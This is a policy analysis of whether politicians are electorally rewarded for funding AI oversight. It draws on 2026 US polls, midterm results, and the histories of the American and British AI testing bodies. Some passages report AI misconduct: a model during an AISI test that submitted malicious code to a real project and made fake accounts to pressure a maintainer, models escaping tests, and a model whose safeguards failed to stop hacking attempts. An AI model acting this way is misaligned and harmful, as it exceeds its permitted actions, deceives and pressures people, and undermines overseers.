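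Gilens and colleagues found a statewide poll to compare with the vote for only one measure, California's 2006 flood control bond. Two weeks before the election, 59.6% of respondents who had made up their minds said they would vote for it, and 64.3% of voters did. Stated support was a good guide in that case, but voters could read on the ballot exactly what they were deciding, whereas someone choosing a governor has to remember flood protection work without a prompt.

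The studies of President Biden's factories allow a rough estimate of how much support disappears between a survey and an election. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, winning a plant raised support by 20 points among people who all knew about the plant and the governor's role. Awareness of clean energy projects was 6 points higher among people living closest to them than among those farthest away, and 41% of Americans held Biden responsible. Multiplying these three figures gives an expected gain of about 0.5 points near the projects. The measured gain for Kamala Harris was 0.15 points, with a margin of error extending up to 0.41.

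On these rough numbers, the experiment overstated the effect about threefold, even after allowing for how few people had noticed the projects and credited the president. That is plausible, because many people who said a plant would make them "more likely" to vote for a governor would have voted that way anyway. Harris was also not the president people credited. Low awareness accounts for far more of the drop, from 20 points to 0.5.

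The same reasoning shows how Healy and Malhotra could have found no reward for prevention even if voters value it. Their margin of error allowed for a gain of at most 0.12 points from a large increase in preparedness money. The gain in the governor experiment was 9.9 points. If everyone who heard about the increase had responded that strongly, at most about one voter in 80 could have heard about it. If the experiment overstated the response threefold, the limit rises to about one in 27. Either share is plausible for spending on hurricane plans and training for fire crews. The election results and the surveys therefore do not contradict each other, though this does not prove that voters would have responded.

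### What this means for AI

None of these experiments asked about AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how much credit politicians would get for AI investment or oversight. Voters would probably give less credit for AI oversight than for disaster prevention, because most people know what a flood does and can picture a levee, while few know what an AI evaluator does. Anderson and colleagues found that information about past disaster costs could increase support for preparedness, but nobody yet has such figures for AI.

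Defence may be a more useful comparison in one respect. Gilens and colleagues point out that people support military spending even though it is prone to corruption and its benefits are hard to see in peacetime. In a 2006 survey they cite, 78% of Americans called national defence a very important priority and 70% said the same of disaster preparedness. AI oversight might gain similar support if voters saw it as protection. But military spending also pays for bases and contracts in particular places, which gives politicians local benefits to claim credit for.

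A direct test would compare the credit respondents give a minister who attracted a data centre, one who paid for more staff to test AI models, and one who only gave a speech about AI safety. Respondents would need to know what each policy cost, and some should hear about the policy from the minister and others from an independent auditor. Another version would tell respondents that evaluators found a dangerous flaw and the company fixed it before release, as Hartmann's respondents read that flood plans had worked.

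## Opinion on AI and the elections of 2026

AI was a prominent issue for the first time in a US congressional campaign in 2026. Polls taken throughout the year suggest that politicians can now lose votes by welcoming an AI data centre, but there is much less sign that they could win votes by paying for oversight.

### What people want from government

The AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. "Too quickly" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

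The poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Governments usually justify spending on compute by citing innovation and foreign rivals, so these results seem unfavourable to investment announcements. Respondents rated each goal separately, though, and did not have to choose between them.

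Other pollsters found similar views on AI's pace. In February, 63% of adults answered "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which also let people say they were not sure. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), a poll from around the start of June, 66% of Republicans chose "too quickly", 12 points more than in AP-NORC's poll. The gap may come from differences in wording or samples, or from President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down.

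General worry about AI predates the 2026 elections. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), 52% of adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a more recent change in a yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup, in which nearly four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Still, a more specific concern probably turned AI into a campaign issue, and data centres are the obvious candidate.

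Many people want rules but doubt that the government can write them. Even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Yet in the poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023.

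Nearly all of this evidence is American. *What does the public think about AI?*, the research group GovAI's review of earlier polling, concluded that the British public, like the American public, may be more concerned than optimistic about AI. It also warned against extending its findings to other parts of the world. A British minister can probably assume that voters feel some unease about AI, but not that they share American anger about particular projects.

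### Concern and salience

An issue can worry most people and still decide few votes. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters its salience, and the measured salience of AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. The table compares five 2026 polls of American voters.

| Poll | What it asked | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll, November | How much of a factor they were in the respondent's vote ("crucial" or "major") | 56% |
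| *The Argument*, May–June | The respondent's two top issues | 6% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% (data centres only) |
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding the respondent's vote, with a free choice of answer | under 0.5% |

The exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted, asked about the subject directly. A voter who cared mostly about the cost of living could truthfully call data centres a major factor too, because many people blame them for higher electricity bills. The *Times* poll let people raise AI themselves, and fewer than one in 200 did. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, reports the exit poll figure, and *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the Reuters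 and *Times* figures.

Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely rank it among their top issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the online magazine *The Argument* thought extinction from AI was likely. About 25% of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, while about 2% thought so and included it. On these rounded figures, roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else.

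Some of those respondents may not have thought hard about the question, since agreeing in a survey that a catastrophe is likely has no consequences for them. Question wording also matters. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question did not name AI.

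An issue with low salience can still matter politically. Hashim and colleagues point out that in battleground states AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the *Times* poll, although fewer than 1% of voters there chose it. Gun safety and abortion have also never been top-five issues for most voters, yet the minority who vote on them can swing an election. It is unclear whether AI has such a bloc of voters yet. If it does, those voters may be voting on jobs or data centres and have no view on model testing.

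### How data centres became a liability

By the spring of 2026 most polls showed clear opposition to building a data centre nearby.

In a survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% against new data centres in their area, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,397 adults in a March Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, and that 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs. The two surveys took place at about the same time, so the 16-point gap in opposition is probably due more to Annenberg's "neutral" option than to a change in opinion. In May, Gallup put opposition at seven in ten.

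In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, more people supported a local data centre (37%) than opposed one (28%). Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to a monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

In November, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Most proposed bans, moratoria (temporary halts to building) or tighter zoning. The industry lost 40 of them by Gage's count, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two industry wins. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). These results do not measure national opinion, because a measure tends to reach the ballot where opponents have already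 organised, but few politicians will want to test whether their own town would vote differently.

It is harder to say how much politicians suffered for welcoming data centres, though some results look dramatic. In South Carolina the Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

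Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI boosters, according to the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. This doesn't show that their support for AI lost them their seats, because Republicans in general leaned towards data centres (3.64 out of 5 on average, against 1.97 for Democrats), and those in marginal seats were in trouble whatever they thought about AI. A fairer test would compare boosters with sceptics of the same party in similar districts.

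Exit polls suggest that party loyalty limited the electoral damage. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted Republican. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising also tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres as well, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have campaigned on the issue in seats that were already difficult to win.

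The evidence suggests that a politician who announces a large commercial data centre now risks blame for electricity bills, water use and favours to rich companies, and can no longer count on the credit that survey respondents gave a governor for winning a factory. The effect on votes was probably small compared with that of Trump's unpopularity. A university supercomputer may escape most of this blame because it is smaller and has no shareholders, and because about half of Americans still call innovation a high priority. Opposition to data centres might therefore lead governments to announce research funding instead, which would leave the gap between investment announcements and oversight much as it is.

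### What the campaign groups bought

Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent money through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage. Of that, the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger rules, or wanted to punish politicians who took AI money, spent $44.4 million.

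The industry had looked far stronger a year earlier. Its main super PAC, Leading the Future, began with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how, by October, the PAC was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter. Gage lists three competitive general election races that it entered, including Graham's, and it lost all three. It finished with more than $20 million unspent.

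Public First, the largest pro-safety network, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network received $40 million from the AI developer Anthropic and backed candidates in both parties. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. This suggests that the candidates' party explains their results far better than their position on AI.

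Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to make AI money a political liability by campaigning against candidates friendly to the industry. All 11 of their targets lost. One senator was on both lists, so the targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

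Win rates are a poor measure of influence. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC could claim to have backed winners in about 92% of its races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Spending on safe seats rewards loyal legislators and makes the group look powerful.

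### Why analysts doubt that AI decided the election

Campaigns behaved as if AI mattered. Candidates from both parties talked about AI-related job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres.

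WilmerHale nevertheless attributes the result to many factors. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The strongest reason to doubt that AI decided the overall result is the size of the Democratic victory. A swing that large across states with and without data centre disputes needs a national cause, and the economy was the issue voters named most often.

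The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI more weight, crediting the Democrats' success partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. This is compatible with Hashim's view if AI mainly made older complaints about prices, jobs and corruption more vivid. Polls cannot cleanly separate anger about electricity bills from anger about the data centres blamed for them.

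Two polls are consistent with the idea that Democrats won the argument about data centres but not the one about AI policy as a whole. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports that an exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. In a September AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither. The two polls questioned different people, and the first poll's sponsor had an interest in the result.

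### Would voters reward a testing budget?

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sees "real potential rewards to either party" that can convince the public it has the right approach to AI. His view has some support, since 39% of adults are not committed to either party on the issue. But people who trust neither party may not believe either one's claims of success.

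Polls showing support for AI oversight give politicians little indication of what kind of oversight voters want. Someone who wants AI to stay "under human control" might be thinking of an off switch, a ban on autonomous weapons or slower development, none of which requires evaluators. People who say the government has done too little to regulate AI might be as satisfied by a law on children's chatbots as by evaluators. The main campaign complaints are about bills, jobs and children, and an evaluator measuring a model's hacking skills would not relieve those harms.

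The cost of testing is unlikely to put voters off. CAISSI's maximum of $10 million a year is about three cents per American, which should not bother even a voter who would refuse a $5 rise in an electricity bill. But the sum is so small that few people would notice if Congress doubled it. Voters can reward a larger testing budget only if they hear about it, believe that it works and care enough to let it affect their vote. The 2026 polls give little reason to expect that voters would believe it works or care enough, and they do not measure whether voters would hear about it.

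Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that voters will judge the new Congress in 2028 by whether its AI policies change how they feel in their daily lives. By that standard, a legislator would do better to cap electricity charges than to hire evaluators.

Evaluators might still benefit, because legislators act on what they think an election meant. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, partly because members now have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. Trump would still have to sign it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who co-wrote an earlier AI bill, already argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms. Members can claim credit for compulsory tests the day they vote for them, but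 the money for the people who run the tests comes in a separate appropriations bill.

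## Case histories: the American centre, the British institute and the incident-reporting offices

The bodies that test AI changed a good deal as AI became a campaign issue. Officials renamed the American centre twice and members of both parties praised it, but its funding stayed almost the same. Ministers gave the British institute a large funding increase and then talked more about a newer body.

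### The American centre and its directors

When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A month later, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre work that both parties could support. The centre was to evaluate Chinese models, including how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and publish the results. It published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that September and in May 2026.

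In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then dropped him within days. Mitchell's sources said the department changed its mind before it had finished hiring him. Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, reports instead that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk".

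Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary, although its spokesman did not say so when he introduced Fall as the next director in April. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had ousted him.

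The department promised a new director within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was doing both jobs.

### The reports that stopped

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of another security agency to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA director decides when AI developers and researchers may see the results. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week later that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. The Commerce Department had already removed details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May, and Transformer found no explanation for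 the removal.

Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. He based his argument more on competition than on safety, writing that published tests help American researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also supported the NSA's role. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a public report on which model is best at breaking into networks would help attackers.

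ABC News slightly overstated the case in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, a joint test with AISI, and several guidance documents. But every model assessment listed since the pause concerns a Chinese model. Khanna complained that even these no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

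The pause matters for the credit-claiming explanation because the administration chose to make the tests of American models harder to learn about. Few voters read NIST reports, but journalists and members of Congress do.

### A unanimous vote for $20 million

On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits funding but doesn't provide it, so the appropriations committees would still have to find the money each year.

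The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million for the centre "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources attributed the low figure to a House rule that stopped the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling that the Appropriations Committee had set. The science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more, and nobody in the room seems to have opposed a larger budget, but the figure stayed the same.

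On the same day, the committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, the government's computing scheme for researchers. In committee at least, members were as willing to support testing as computing.

The centre's problems went beyond money. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, Fall received a technical briefing and his staff apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The centre also had slightly more to spend than its appropriation, because it was drawing on a $10 million government technology loan over two years. The loan brought its funds for the year to about $15 million, which is why Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, while ABC News put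 it at eight times.

### Reporting to the White House

On 29 September Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the centre became CAISSI. Two weeks later the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left.

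In November two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that critics fear the executive branch will alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The centre had little independence to lose, though critics can point to the events of the summer. Lutnick set it up in its current form on his own authority, and until Congress passes a law, a commerce secretary or president can reorganise it at will. The pause on reports came while the centre still answered only to the Commerce Department, at least formally.

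The hopeful reading has some support too. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. That fits the export-control episode, in which the centre tested a model and its results seem to have had little influence. But the centre's salaries still depend on Congress, and moving three senior people out of a small office leaves fewer to do the testing. By early December there was no sign of extra money or of a published assessment of an American model, so the critics had the stronger case.

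### How British tests became news

In April 2023 the British government announced the taskforce that became AISI as a way to help the country build and adopt safe AI. Its first £100 million therefore looked much like an investment announcement. Under its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce turned to safety research over the summer, and by November ministers were presenting it to foreign leaders as an institute. Starting this way probably made it easier to fund, since nobody had to win support for a new inspectorate from scratch.

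AISI has since acquired connections that the American centre lacks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found, according to Transformer.

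In July 2026 AISI and the American centre tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into computer systems. Khanna cited the joint result in his letter to Lutnick as evidence in the argument over who should run the American centre.

AISI also made news unintentionally. During an AISI test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, AISI described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm resulted. The evaluators had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

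The institute's budget went up soon after it had an accident of its own. Under Weaver's theory of blame avoidance, a minister might have kept some distance from it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute in late October as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the case for inspectors in a speech on 12 October. He said early laws against child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four for thousands of mills. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called the inspectorate modest and insufficient, but also the start of an important principle. He also praised AISI as "a brilliant part of the British state".

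He claimed credit for other things, saying "I was proud" of banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, of standing up to "the richest man in the world", and of announcing a social media ban for under-16s. One speech is thin evidence, but it is what we would expect from Mayhew's argument, because a minister can more easily claim credit for a ban than for findings made by AISI's staff.

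### The package of October 2026

HM Treasury announced the AI package twelve days after the speech and four days before the Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing, which the newspaper said had put pressure on governments to act. The table shows the four programmes listed under security.

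| Programme | Public money | Where it appears in HM Treasury's release |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million, including £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab | First in the security list; the lab opens the AI minister's quotation |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Second in the list; in none of the three ministers' quotations |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Third in the list |
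| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Fourth in the list |

Of these, only AISI's money pays for oversight of AI.

The language differs as well. HM Treasury called the laboratory "world-first" and named its partners, while Narayan called it "a major new global institution". The description in AISI's entry is accurate but gives newspapers little to put in a headline. According to the entry, the money will keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks through testing, research and technical standards.

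The government also announced the new lab separately, six hours before the Treasury's announcement went online. The headline figure in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) is "up to £300mn", three times the public contribution. The rest is up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in computing, model credits and technical support. None of this is cash, and companies can put a generous value on credits for their own models. The announcement mentions AISI only as an example for the lab to follow in attracting talent and moving quickly.

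So ministers gave the lab more prominence than AISI, although the lab received £20 million less public money. Press coverage was less consistent. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) led with the lab, but Hürriyet Daily News put AISI's money first and explained what AISI does.

Ministers had ordinary reasons to talk about the lab. A new organisation needs explaining, unlike an existing one, and protection from disease is easier to understand than a test of a model's hacking ability. The lab also had some famous partners whom journalists could name. These reasons would apply even if ministers were not thinking about votes, though they would also help a minister who was.

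Oversight was also not the main purpose of the package. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totalled the named items at £621 million, a figure the government had not published. AISI's share is about a fifth of that. Most of the money outside the security list was for building up British AI, including the Sovereign AI Fund and a chip-design academy.

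### Who receives incident reports

Britain's October package included little for incident reporting. American states and the European Union have gone furthest in requiring it for the most advanced models.

| Law | Who receives the reports | Deadline | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
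| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

California's SB 53 assigns AI incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The law appropriates no money for this work, so funding for any staff has to come from the state's ordinary budget. The office must also set up a way for the public to report incidents, and it receives summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

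The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An episode like the July breach of Hugging Face would go unreported unless it fit that last description. The narrow definition keeps the desk's workload small, but the desk may miss the minor failures that warn of larger ones.

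Californians do not know what developers have filed, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law and the emergency office's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. New York's law takes effect the same day, so developers have nothing to file there yet. The New York office is part of a department that regulates banks and insurers and is used to examining companies' records, which may make it a better place for the office than a disaster agency.

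In Europe the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cyber security breach. The office's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and the Act requires officials to protect companies' confidential information. For other high-risk AI systems, companies are to report to national authorities, most of which were not ready by the spring of 2026.

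The American federal government has concentrated on guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, explains that under the AI Action Plan NIST and its centre are to work with industry to include AI in existing incident-response standards. By the autumn the centre had published key practices for developers whose models misbehave during training and testing. One of the bills that the House science committee approved in June would have NIST run a programme to track AI flaws, which would be voluntary for companies.

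Incident desks earn even less credit than evaluators do, because an evaluation can end in a published report, while the reports an incident desk receives are confidential by design. Confidentiality may be worthwhile, since companies will tell an official more if rivals and journalists cannot read it, but it leaves a governor with little to show voters.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Enforcement is much easier to see. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also alleged that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading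 age-specific protections".

The lawsuits have most of what politicians need to claim credit, including a famous company, identifiable victims and a named official who has decided to act. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 of the 50 states. The timing, three weeks before the midterms, may be a coincidence. Families had already been suing OpenAI, and an attorney general who wanted only to protect children might well have sued in the same month.

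The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

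The attorneys general and the FTC used general consumer protection powers, under which a company can be liable for deceiving its customers whatever it sells, so they needed no new AI law or agency. This is the fire-alarm oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described. Offices with many other duties fund it from their general budgets, so it never appears as spending on AI oversight.

Lawsuits and subpoenas do some of the work of oversight bodies, and do it better in one respect, because the FTC can compel a company to hand over its records and neither AISI nor CAISI can. But investigators usually start after the harm has happened, and they examine whether a company misled people, which is a narrower question than whether its next model is safe. A well-staffed incident-reporting office would already have some of the kinds of documents the FTC wanted.

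### Incidents, names and security

Three things might explain which oversight bodies got money: a recent incident, a new name, and a presentation that stressed security over safety or regulation. The table compares them with six decisions.

| Decision | After AI security incidents? | New name or body? | Presented as security? | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, April 2023 | No | Yes | Not mainly | £100 million |
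| AISI's renaming, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Flat budget in the next Spending Review |
| American centre's renaming, June 2025 | No | Yes | Partly | Still at most $10 million |
| AISI's increase, October 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | £120 million more |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | Yes, though not biological ones | Yes | Yes | £100 million |
| American centre's renaming, autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No increase by early December |

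Renaming an existing body has the weakest record of increasing its funding. AISI and the American centre have changed names three times between them, and none of the changes came with an increase. AISI received its extra £120 million while keeping the same name. Setting up a new body worked better, but a new body needs some funding to exist.

The role of security is hard to judge because it features to some degree in nearly every row. It may explain what kind of AI spending ministers like to announce. The October package listed AI oversight alongside defence against hackers and disease, where it probably met less resistance than if it had been labelled regulation.

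Incidents look like the best explanation for the increase in Britain, where a flat budget rose by half within months of them. But the American centre could point to the same incidents, which involved American companies' models. In July Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that if "some scary thing happens", there might suddenly be a lot of interest in strengthening the centre. That month, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were in the news for attacking real targets. There was interest, but the centre's appropriation did not change. One possible reason is that a British chancellor can add money at the next Budget, while the centre has to wait for Congress to agree on a spending bill.

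Six decisions in two countries are too few to separate these causes. Britain had also changed its prime minister and chancellor since the 2025 Spending Review, and AISI had warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, so AISI's budget might have risen without any incident. The sample is also biased towards bodies that journalists follow, so an inspectorate that quietly lost money after an accident would not be in the table.

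Older regulators offer a better test because aviation, medicines and nuclear power have had decades of accidents and annual budgets. A researcher could compare changes in an inspectorate's funding after a serious accident with changes at similar inspectorates that had a quiet year. For AI, the next evidence will be the American spending bill for fiscal 2027, the first that Congress has written since models escaped from their tests.

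## Explanations that do not depend on credit: budget rules, lobbying and the case for growth

A finance minister with no interest in votes might still spend far more on compute than on evaluators, because of accounting rules, lobbying, a sincere belief in growth or doubts about oversight. Some of these factors explain things that credit claiming does not.

### How Britain's fiscal rules treat machines and salaries

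Fiscal rules are limits a government sets on its own borrowing. Britain's main rule, in HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026), requires a surplus on the current budget in 2029-30. Revenue must cover day-to-day costs such as salaries, so the government may borrow only to invest. A second rule requires debt to be falling as a share of the economy by the same year. According to HM Treasury's *A strong fiscal framework* (2024), this second rule was meant to unlock the investment needed for growth.

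Parliament also approves a separate limit for each kind of spending, and departments cannot normally move capital money into salaries. For 2026-27, DSIT (2026) asked for £15.2 billion for capital spending and £918 million for day-to-day costs. The table shows roughly how the two fiscal rules would treat £100 million of borrowed money spent in the target year.

| What the £100 million buys | Current budget rule | Debt rule |
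|---|---|---|
| A year of inspectors' salaries | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| A supercomputer that lasts five years | Counts gradually as the machine loses value, at about £20 million a year | Counts in full |
| Shares in an AI company | Does not count | Hardly counts, because the shares are an asset |

The fiscal rules constrain share purchases least because, as the Institute for Government's *Current UK fiscal rules* explains, the government now subtracts financial assets, including stakes in private companies, when it measures debt. DSIT set aside £49.8 million for such investments through its Sovereign AI programme in 2026-27.

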